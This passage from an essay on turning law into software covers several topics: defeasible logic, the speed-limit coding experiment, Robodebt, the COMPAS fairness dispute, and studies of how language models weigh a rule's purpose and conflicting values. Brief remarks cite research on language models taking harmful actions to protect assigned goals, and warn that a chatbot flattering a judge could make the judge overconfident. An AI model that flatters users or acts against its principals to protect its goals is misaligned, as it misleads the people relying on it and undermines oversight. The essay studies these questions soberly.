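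Manning did not want to punish the surgeon. He thought that judges could reach sensible results in many of the familiar cases by reading the words in context, including background conventions such as the defence of necessity, and that constitutional review could deal with laws that were still irrational. His objection works better against *Holy Trinity* than against *Kirby*, since legislators are unlikely to have insisted on letting murder suspects finish their mail rounds. His alternative also leaves judges considerable freedom, because they must decide what counts as context. But the worry about who may rewrite a rule is at least as serious when a software company rewrites it.

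### Why nobody can code every exception

The obvious remedy is to write the exceptions down. Lucy quotes a 1921 passage in which Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the ideal system, "if it were attainable", would be a code "at once so flexible ..." that it supplied the right rule in advance for every situation.

The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of relevant facts. If ten yes-or-no facts about a vehicle could affect the right answer, they combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Thirty such facts combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion. A few general clauses would cover most of these combinations, so the count alone does not make the task impossible. Knowing which facts will matter is harder. Nobody drafting park rules in 1950 would have thought of delivery robots. The computer scientist John McCarthy called a version of this difficulty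 the qualification problem. In the standard example, a programmer writing a program to predict whether a car will start can list conditions such as a charged battery and fuel in the tank, but cannot list every conceivable obstacle, such as a potato in the exhaust pipe.

Ordinary logic also copes badly with exceptions, because a new fact can never remove an old conclusion. Once a program has deduced that all vehicles are prohibited and therefore that this one is, learning that it is an ambulance changes nothing. Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, allows stronger rules to override weaker ones. A simple version of the park rules might be:

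- R1: if something is a vehicle, it is prohibited.
- R2: if it is an ambulance on a call, it is permitted.
- R3: if its route crosses the unsafe bridge, it is prohibited.
- Ranking: R3 overrides R2, and R2 overrides R1.

The program finds every rule whose conditions the facts meet. It accepts a conclusion if at least one of those rules supports it and a stronger rule overrides each opposing rule. Only R1 applies to a delivery van on the main path, so the van is prohibited. For an ambulance on a call, R1 and R2 both apply, and R2 overrides R1, so the ambulance is allowed. If the ambulance heads for the unsafe bridge, R3 also applies and overrides R2, so the ambulance is prohibited.

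This suits statutes, which tend to state a general provision and then qualify it. Drafters can add an exception without rewriting everything else, and programmers can make the code follow the layout of the law. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code that mirrors it "section by section, clause by clause". That should make it easier for a lawyer to compare the program with the law. The language is also well suited to mathematical proofs that the calculations are correct.

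But a faithful translation preserves any absurdity in the original rules. Somebody has to write R2, rank it above R1 and decide what counts as being "on a call". The memorial truck triggers only R1, so the program bans it. When two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, defeasible logic usually draws no conclusion, so the program can at least pass the case to a person. When the written rules agree on a bad result, there is no such sign of a problem. An engineer could add a final rule that overrides the others whenever they would give an absurd result, but that rule is a standard, which hand-coded software cannot apply.

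### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit seems to need less interpretation than almost any other law. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who each separately wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

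The programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy who had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had instructions to implement "the letter of the law". Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the alternative as coding the law's intent and tolerating minor infractions. Some students also received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

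Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that students' programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit, all for the same drive. Programs that followed the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would.

Part of the spread came from the speed limit not specifying where one offence ends and the next begins. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and a driver stays 2 km/h over the limit for five minutes. A programmer could count 300 offences, or one, or none after allowing a margin. An officer with a speed gun usually takes a single reading, so the people who drafted the law had little reason to address this. Hills also caused trouble, because the car exceeded the limit on them even with its cruise control set to the limit.

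After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that many laws rest on an unstated assumption that enforcement will be lenient. A fine that seems reasonable when police catch one speeder in a thousand could be ruinous if cameras caught every one. They propose that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep some inefficiency at another, usually by keeping a person involved. They also note that engineers have already built a little leniency into many red-light cameras, which allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

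Police officers don't extend leniency equally, whereas a published margin of 5 km/h applies to every driver. Where a government can foresee the need for leniency, it may be better to write it into the code than to leave it to officers. But someone with rule-making authority, rather than a student programmer, should choose the margin.

Adding lawyers to the team doesn't reliably solve the translation problem either. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked fifteen teams to turn part of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code into a tool that gives legal advice. Nine teams contained only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not recognize the errors. These were small teams of students, but Australia's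 welfare agency did much worse despite having more time and money.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the agency began using software to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office, but a person's entitlement depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Where the agency had no fortnightly figures, the software divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount each fortnight.

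Consider a woman who earned 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights of work, then had no income for the other 13 and claimed benefits.

What she earned: 13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0 = 26,000 dollars

What the software assumed: 26 × 1,000 = 26,000 dollars

The totals agree, but the software credited her with 1,000 dollars in each fortnight when she earned nothing. Suppose the full benefit was 500 dollars a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In a fortnight with no income she was entitled to the full 500 dollars, but the software would calculate her entitlement as 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50 dollars. It would therefore find an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars over the 13 fortnights, although she owed nothing.

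The absurd result did not raise a hard question of law. The rule depended on what she had earned in each fortnight, and anyone with the payslips could apply it and get a sensible result. An annual average matches fortnightly income only when earnings are steady, which is unlikely for people who move on and off benefits. The agency lacked the facts, used a false assumption instead, and left recipients to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

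The agency could have prevented this without a wiser judge or a more capable model, by obtaining payroll records from employers or dropping the claim when it could not get them. According to a royal commission's 2023 report, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on it was invalid. In total, the government had unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. Escher and colleagues cite assessments that blamed the design partly on a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to save money.

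### The "napalm girl" photograph

When Facebook removed a famous war photograph in 2016, the difficulty did lie in the rule. The Norwegian writer Tom Egeland had posted it as one of several pictures that changed the history of warfare. It shows children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam in 1972, among them nine-year-old Kim Phuc, naked and badly burned. The newspaper *Aftenposten* protested on its front page, and when Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the picture, Facebook removed her post too. The company first said it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one instance and not in others, but it soon gave way and restored the picture.

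Facebook's rule banned nude images of children, so even a perfect image classifier would have removed the photograph. Two former employees told Reuters that the company had used it in training as an example of what human reviewers should remove, because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented.

The trainers' reason complicates the usual story of a rule applied mindlessly to a famous picture. Removing the photograph does nothing to prevent sexual exploitation, but if the rule's purpose includes protecting a child's dignity, the photograph is closer to what the rule was meant to cover. Kim Phuc, by then in her fifties, said she was saddened by people who focused on the nudity rather than the picture's message.

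A few weeks later, Facebook announced that it would allow more newsworthy material that broke its rules. Nobody can list all newsworthy pictures in advance, so the company had in effect added to its rule a standard that a person or a program would have to apply.

### Can language models follow the spirit of a rule?

Language models can at least attempt to apply a standard like newsworthiness, because they can consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested whether models do this the way people do. The researchers used short stories about rules, including a restaurant's ban on dogs "to stop noisy interruptions by unruly pets", and varied the wording and the purpose separately.

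| Who enters the restaurant | Does this break the wording? | Does this defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with her noisy pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A woman with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A man taking a friend to lunch | No | No |

In the first experiment, which finished collecting data in January 2025, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, each run 240 times) rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the person in each story had broken the rule. Everyone saw sixteen cases, four for each of four rules. Half saw published stories that might have been in the models' training data, and half saw matching stories that the researchers wrote after that training had ended.

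Wording and purpose both affected people's ratings and those of all four models. Breaking the rule's wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the published stories and 2.8 points in the new ones. The researchers had not expected the effect to be smaller in the new stories, but it was smaller for all four models too. This is good evidence against simple memorization, since a model that only repeated published answers would not be expected to shift in the same direction on stories it had never seen.

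In a later experiment with four small, newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still followed people's closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91 and a minimum of 0.78. The researchers also varied how much five models available by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. This made no detectable difference for most of the models, though Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the rule's wording when it reasoned more.

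The results were less consistent when the researchers mentioned time limits. People rely more on a rule's wording when they must wait 15 seconds than when they must answer within four. A sentence about time doesn't change how long these models compute, so a model that had learned the concept should ignore it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, which looks more like imitation of human answers.

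A model can match people's ratings and still be wrong about the law. The participants were recruited online and were not judges, and they said only whether somebody had broken the rule, not whether anyone should enforce it. A waiter can think that the service dog breaks the rule and still let it in. The stories also stated each rule's purpose, whereas Facebook and the judges in *Holy Trinity* were not told the purpose, and much of the argument was about what it was. A model that can recognize a rule's purpose may still not act on it, as with GPT-5, which was strongly formalist in Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's experiments.

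The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 for the models, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. If the public is evenly split over a type of case, a platform that uses one model may decide nearly every such case the same way. That would make its decisions more consistent, but it could hide the public's disagreement.

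### Does recognizing an absurd result give software authority to avoid it?

Even if a model reliably recognized that fining the ambulance was absurd, that would not give it the power to cancel the fine. A clerk in the fines office may see the absurdity just as clearly but only be able to report it. Judge Gray thought that even New York's highest court lacked the power to disinherit a murderer.

Schauer's work suggests caution, because people often make rules when they don't trust whoever will apply them to judge what the rule's purpose requires. If the restaurant owner doesn't trust the doorman to assess dogs, the doorman shouldn't let this one in just because he is confident it is quiet. Software would need a good record over many cases before it could be trusted to make such judgments, and somebody would have to answer for its mistakes.

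A judge who makes an exception gives reasons in public, and a higher court or the legislature can respond, whereas a system that makes the same exception every time changes the rule for everybody, possibly without anyone noticing. Manning's objection to judges is therefore stronger against software that departs from a rule on its own initiative, but much weaker if the rule-maker grants that power in advance. For example, a city council could authorise the system to cancel a fine whenever enforcing it would plainly defeat the purpose of the ban, and require a public record of each cancellation.

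It also matters whether software departs from a rule's wording to excuse people or to punish them. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people sometimes consider a person culpable for violating the spirit of a law without breaking its letter. In the restaurant stories, both people and models also gave higher ratings when only the rule's purpose had been violated. Software that judged this way would punish the woman with the parrot. Criminal courts in many countries are not allowed to extend an offence like this, because people are entitled to know beforehand what is forbidden. A council could let software make exceptions to a rule but never extend it. That would work for fines, but not for disputes between private parties, where an exception that helps one side harms the other. In *Riggs*, the exception that disinherited Elmer benefited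 his aunts.

Even an authorised system will make mistakes. Absurd results are rare, so even an accurate model could cancel many more proper fines than absurd ones. A council might accept that for parking, but a tax authority probably would not for large debts. It could instead let the software suspend the demand until a person had looked at the case. Suspension also requires some authority, but much less, because the rule stays the same and nobody has to pay in the meantime. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debts themselves, and many paid debts they did not owe because they could not find an old payslip.

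## Can a program weigh values that conflict?

People who agree that nobody should fine an ambulance may still disagree about whether a search engine should grant a man's request to stop linking his name to an old newspaper report of his bankruptcy. The report is accurate, so his privacy conflicts with the public's interest in knowing. Deciding how far one value should give way to another in a particular case is called balancing.

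Search engines in Europe have had to balance these two values since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a Spaniard who objected to links to 1998 notices about the sale of his property for debt. Google has since received requests to remove links to millions of web pages, so it has good reason to want a program that can do the weighing.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy turned balancing into arithmetic. Like Dworkin, he held that principles have weight. He wanted to answer critics such as Jürgen Habermas, who objected that judges had no rational standard for weighing rights and did it arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy's formula gives each side a score:

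score = intensity × abstract weight × certainty

Intensity measures how badly the decision would damage that side's value in this case. Alexy used 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious damage. Abstract weight measures how important the value is regardless of the case. Certainty measures how well the evidence supports the factual claims, with 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. The side with the higher score wins.

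Suppose the links would seriously harm the bankrupt man's privacy (4), but he can't show that employers search for his name, so the harm is only half certain (½). The public interest is moderate (2) because he now looks after a local charity's money, which nobody disputes (1). If privacy and public information matter equally in general, both abstract weights are 1.

Privacy: 4 × 1 × ½ = 2

Public interest: 2 × 1 × 1 = 2

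The result is a tie, and a change to any one grade would break it. If the man produces a letter from an employer who turned him down because of the article, the certainty of the harm rises to 1 and privacy outweighs the public interest by 4 to 2. If a reviewer thinks that handling a charity's money makes the public interest serious, the public interest outweighs privacy by the same margin.

Ties are common on such a coarse scale. With equal abstract weights, the grades for intensity and certainty can combine in 81 ways, and 19 of those are ties. Alexy accepted this and thought a tie leaves the legislature free to choose. A program that handles requests needs a rule for ties, and whoever chooses a rule such as "when in doubt, keep the link" is making a decision about privacy.

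The result also depends on the scale. If serious harm counted as 3 instead of 4, privacy would score 1.5 and lose. Alexy chose a scale that doubles because he thought a right becomes harder to override as the interference with it deepens. That is plausible, but nothing in the bankrupt man's file shows that serious harm is twice as bad as moderate harm rather than one and a half times as bad.

One of Alexy's examples is a 1992 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks. Alexy read the Constitutional Court as treating the award as a serious interference with free expression. On his reading, the court regarded "born murderer" as satire that did moderate harm at most, so it overturned that part of the award. It regarded "cripple"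 as a serious humiliation, which made the harm to the officer equal to the interference with expression, so the award for that insult stood. Alexy's formula reproduces the decision only after the judges have decided that one insult was satire and the other a humiliation.

The formula therefore structures a judgement but doesn't supply the grades. The structure is still useful, because two reviewers who disagree about the bankrupt man can find out whether they differ over the evidence or over the importance of charities. A language model will supply grades for any case it is given, but somebody then has to explain why its grade of "serious" should count.

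### Weighted objectives

Engineers usually have more than two options. Their standard method is to score each option on each value, multiply each score by that value's weight, and add the results. Suppose a platform is choosing among four settings for its threat filter and has scored each setting from 0 to 100 on each value.

| Setting | Safety | Free expression |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 40 |
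| Middle | 70 | 70 |
| Loose | 40 | 90 |
| Patchy | 62 | 62 |

A program can discard Patchy without weighing the two values against each other, because Middle is better on both. Strict, Middle and Loose are harder to rank, since moving from one to another always gains on one value and loses on the other. Economists call a set of options like this the Pareto frontier.

Choosing within the set requires weights. If safety and expression each get half the weight, Middle wins with 70 points, while Strict and Loose get 65 each. Strict wins if safety gets more than 60% of the weight, and Loose wins if it gets less than 40%. A program can calculate these thresholds, which show when a disagreement about weights doesn't affect the result. For example, managers don't need to settle whether safety deserves 45% or 55%, because Middle wins either way. But no calculation from the scores can show whether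 safety deserves 55% or 65%.

Adding up scores can also exclude an option without anyone intending it. Suppose Middle doesn't work. Patchy is now a real compromise, since neither Strict nor Loose beats it on both values, but it can't win under any weights. With equal weights, Patchy scores 62 points while Strict and Loose each score 65, and any other weights help one of the extremes even more. A company that wanted a compromise would need a different formula, perhaps one that chose the setting whose lower score is highest.

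### Options that are on a par

Assigning weights to values assumes an exchange rate between them, such as how many points of safety equal one point of expression. Philosophers who call two values incommensurable deny that they share a common unit. A choice between such values can still be easy. Goodman (2021) points out in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that no unit measures the enjoyment of watching television against that of falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them.

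Goodman builds on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates her argument with someone choosing between music and accountancy. Accountancy offers more financial security and music more artistic pleasure, and after much thought neither career seems better overall. If the two were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better choice. But an extra 500 dollars a year does not make accountancy the obvious choice, so the original careers were not equal.

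Goodman argues that AI is limited by parity, where neither of two options is better and they aren't equal either. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces success to a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they can't represent parity. On Chang's account, people who face options on a par can commit themselves to one, and the commitment gives them a new reason for it, as when someone resolves to be a person who puts music first. Goodman concludes that machines can't settle these choices and that handing one to a machine would be unconscionable. Kozlovski's claim is weaker and more defensible. He grants that an algorithm that picked a career would be easy to write, but says that anyone who relied on it would give up authorship of part of their own life.

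There are good replies to both. The extra 500 dollars may show only that the person is unsure which career is better or, as the philosopher John Broome argued, that "better" is a vague word. Chang answers the charge of ignorance with the example of someone who has just sampled apple pie and lemon sorbet. This person knows exactly how each tastes, and may still find that adding whipped cream to the pie doesn't settle which is tastier. The example helps, but people can be unsure even about what they enjoy.

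Goodman's technical argument is weaker than his philosophical one. The number used in training measures how well a program performs its task, not how good each option is. A language model trained to reduce its prediction errors can still answer that two careers are on a par. A conventional program can also store a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, and return every option on the Pareto frontier. Parity is still an objection to a program that scores each option and presents the highest-scoring one as the right answer.

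Choosing case by case between options that are on a par can also leave the chooser worse off. Suppose someone swaps an accounting job for one in music because the two are on a par, and later, for the same reason, swaps music for the same accounting job at 500 dollars a year less. Each swap looked reasonable, but together they lost the person money. People can make this mistake as easily as programs can, and a program that keeps a record of its earlier choices can avoid it.

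Chang's idea of commitment also fits private life better than public decisions. The musician can choose a career by committing to be a certain sort of person, but the bankrupt man has no reason to care what sort of person the reviewer of his request commits to being. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, extend parity to decisions that affect many people, where choices become political because those people have different interests and unequal power. They distinguish uncertainty about a norm, which a system might reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, which more data can't resolve because there is no agreed standard to learn. They want the people affected to deliberate about the standard.

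A legislature or regulator could commit to a conception of fairness and leave software to apply it. Goodman allows for this, since he says people can make such a commitment and then build it into a system. His argument therefore restricts who may set the weights much more than who may use them.

### The COMPAS dispute

Fairness can be one of the conflicting values, as a 2016 argument over American risk scores showed. COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Julia Angwin and three colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. In *Machine Bias*, they reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

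Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants the tool rated as higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Both sides had calculated correctly from largely the same records.

A simpler example shows how that can happen. Two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

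| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which is the kind of fairness Northpointe defended. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. ProPublica reported this kind of unfairness.

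No adjustment of the tool removes the conflict. Let p be the share of a group who will reoffend, known as its base rate. Let c be the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Out of every person in the group, the tool correctly flags p × c. For each correct flag there are (1 − v) ÷ v false ones. Dividing the false flags by the people who won't reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

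false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

Group A: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

Group B: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10

If c and v are the same in both groups, only the first fraction can differ, and it must differ whenever the base rates do. The exceptions are tools that never raise a false alarm and tools that never catch anyone.

Equalising the false positive rates replaces one unfairness with another. Suppose a different tool still catches 60% of reoffenders in each group but wrongly flags 20% of the others. In group A, it flags 300 reoffenders and 100 other people, so 75% of its flags are right. In group B, it flags 120 reoffenders and 160 other people, so only 43% are right. A judge who knew this would have to treat the same flag as much stronger evidence against a defendant from group A. Engineers can also equalise error rates by setting a different cut-off for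 each group, but then two defendants with identical scores may be treated differently because of their group.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. They considered three conditions: that a score mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that the same hold for people who don't reoffend. All three can be met only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Goodman's summary of the proof wrongly describes the last two conditions as being about people whom the program recommends or rejects, when they are about people who do or don't go on to reoffend.

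More accurate prediction would shrink the conflict, but nobody can predict reoffending nearly well enough to shrink it to the level in this example. If the tool flagged 90% of reoffenders and 90% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend, the false positive rates would be 10% and 2.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of 30.

The arithmetic also applies to people. A judge relying on experience alone or a parole board that had never used a computer would face the same conflict, but nobody would normally have the figures to show it. The conflict is therefore poor evidence that people should decide instead of a program.

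One of two incompatible aims can still be better, so the conflict between the two kinds of fairness doesn't prove Goodman's conclusion that they are on a par. The purpose of the flag may give a reason to prefer one. If judges use it to lengthen sentences, a use that Wisconsin's highest court considered in *State v. Loomis*, a false alarm may keep someone in prison for extra months, so false positive rates matter a great deal. If a probation office uses it only to offer places on a voluntary drug programme, a false alarm does little harm, but a reoffender who isn't flagged may lose the chance of help.

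The base rates also need checking. COMPAS studies count someone as reoffending when police arrest or charge them again. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear to reoffend more even if they behave no differently from people elsewhere. Some of the apparent conflict between values may then come from not knowing how often people actually reoffend.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

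Even someone who has all the facts may not know what ought to be done. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this normative uncertainty. She distinguishes it from disagreement, since one person alone can be unsure, and from the problem of making a machine do what its makers want. In a children's television programme she cites, for example, children who know what they want tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash.

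Programmers who face normative uncertainty often encode the theory they find most plausible. Cox criticizes this approach with two imaginary cases. In one, a judge thinks there is a 51% chance that the correct theory of judging permits a ruling for either party, and a 49% chance that it permits only a ruling for the plaintiff. A program that followed the more likely theory might well rule for the defendant, which would be wrong if the other theory is correct. There is no reason to take that risk, because a ruling for the plaintiff is permitted by both theories.

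In the other case, the judge is 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant, but on that theory a ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake. On the rival theory, a ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. Suppose a minor mistake has a weight of 1 and a huge one has a weight of 100.

Expected cost of ruling for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Expected cost of ruling for the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10

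The judge should probably rule for the plaintiff, even though that goes against the theory she thinks is nine times more likely to be true. People use the same reasoning when they insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

But the figures of 1 and 100 are invented, and Cox acknowledges in a footnote that this is the difficulty. The calculation works only if both theories measure mistakes on the same scale, and some theories have no scale at all. A theory that counts lives saved has no unit in common with one that forbids using a person as a mere means. Incommensurability therefore makes it hard to compare theories about how to weigh values, just as it made it hard to set the weights. Cox says that nobody has a solution. The case with the 51% theory needs no common scale, however, so a program could at least look for rulings that every plausible theory accepts.

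Cox also applies the idea to the reasons that judges give. In her hypothetical case, a woman named Turner hacks into a runaway driverless car to steer it away from a crowd, and it hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. Turner has a complete defence on one theory, because she acted to protect the public, but none on another, because she used Primo as a means of saving others. The judge finds both theories equally likely, and under each, the opposite ruling is obviously wrong. Cox argues that he may rationally flip a coin but shouldn't say so in his opinion, because the case is not a toss-up under either theory. His published reasons will then differ from what decided the case. Cox concludes that people can't object to machines merely because the reasons a machine states may not be its real ones, since the same is true of a conscientious judge.

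The conclusion depends heavily on the case being clear under both theories. Judges sometimes write that a case was close, and a reasonable theory of judging could support that. Cox accepts that some judges admit their uncertainty but thinks this has a downside.

She proposes asking how much a decision-maker should settle at once. Most software settles thousands of cases in advance. That suits driving, where there is no time to think, and Cox defends a "Squirrel Rule" of never swerving for squirrels. A court can decide one dispute and address new issues as they arise in later ones, which is often wiser when nobody is sure of the principle. Language models resemble both, because they take cases one at a time but may apply the same leanings to all of them.

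Cox is more hopeful about programs that remain unsure of their objectives and ask people questions. She also suggests that judges could use language models to find conflicts among their own principles, but she warns that a chatbot that flatters its user could make a judge overconfident.

### How language models settle conflicts

Language models usually give an answer when asked to choose between values, and researchers have begun to measure which values they favour. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) tested a range of models on value conflicts from several contexts. The models consistently chose safety over human autonomy and transparency, and generally chose privacy and fairness over performance. Their priorities correlated very strongly with those of a representative sample of Americans and of people who work in AI. However, when fairness conflicted with privacy, some of the models, including Google's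 Gemini Flash models, gave no clear preference more than half the time.

An answer of "no clear preference" could mean that the model treats the options as equal or on a par, or that it is avoiding the question. Researchers could narrow this down with Chang's test, by improving one option slightly and asking again. If the model then gave a clear preference, it had been treating the options as roughly equal.

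Other methods do not allow for parity. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes earlier work in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility, a single number, to each outcome. A model that must always choose will produce some ranking, whether or not it has a reason for each choice. The paper's review of earlier work also notes that models' priorities change when researchers ask for open-ended answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

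Models' priorities also change between general questions and particular cases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire about values with the choices they made in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models tended to give less priority to abstract values concerned with the wider system and more to practical values tied to people and relationships. A government agency that tested a model with a questionnaire might therefore learn little about how the model would decide real cases. People are inconsistent in similar ways. Psychologists have known for decades that people can choose one option over another and still put a higher price on the one they rejected.

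The largest of these tests examined the documents that companies write to guide their models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats.

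The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each reply from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 (roughly 73%) produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 (roughly 23%) produced substantial disagreement across most of them. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a conflict and made many harder by giving the user a strong opinion, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Companies have since replaced most of the twelve models.

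OpenAI's models disagreed with one another even though the company trains them to follow the same published document. Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether five OpenAI models had complied with it. The judges found a problem with all five replies in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. The researchers see this as a sign of flaws in the document, since five very different replies that all break the rules suggest that no reply could satisfy them. Some of those requests may simply have been difficult. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the document differently, so counting violations also required some of the judgement that the document was meant to replace.

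The models' priorities also differed by company. Claude models gave more priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini models to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. An organisation that picks a model for its price or speed is also picking which values get priority, and it may change those priorities without noticing when it changes supplier.

Alexy's formula could provide a partial remedy. A search engine could have a language model grade the harm to the bankrupt man's privacy, the public interest and the evidence for each, then have ordinary code calculate the result from the grades. The grades would determine the outcome, unlike an explanation that a model writes after deciding. Different models would still grade some cases differently, but the man could see that his request failed because the model had rated the harm to him as moderate, and could argue that it was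 serious.

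## How do language models decide when tested against judges?

Grading the harm to the bankrupt man's privacy settles only part of his case, but researchers have also had language models decide whole cases and compared the results with judges' earlier decisions. Differences are hard to interpret because someone still has to determine whether the model or the judge decided better.

### A war crimes appeal

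The best-known comparison reuses an experiment on human judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal drawn from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The portrayal should have made no legal difference. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions and decided whether to affirm the lower court's decision.

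*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which precedent had no detectable effect on judges' decisions, but the rates at which they affirmed differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors who answered a survey had expected precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like. Only about eight judges saw each version, and the precedent was weak, so the experiment can't show that judges ignore precedent in general.

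Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o almost the same task. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. GPT-4o decided much like the law students who had also taken part in the experiment.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they describe asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, separately, telling it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The post, which the chatbot Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, concludes that the formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. Failed prompts can't establish this, because a network with the same architecture might decide quite differently if trained on different examples.

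A simpler explanation may be that models learn about judging largely from what judges publish, and these judges left the defendant's character out of their written reasons even though it apparently affected their decisions. Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, when he said that models train on the "official story" of law, without access to the motives behind it. If so, a model that imitated judicial writing perfectly would be more formalist than the judges who wrote it.

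### Which state's law?

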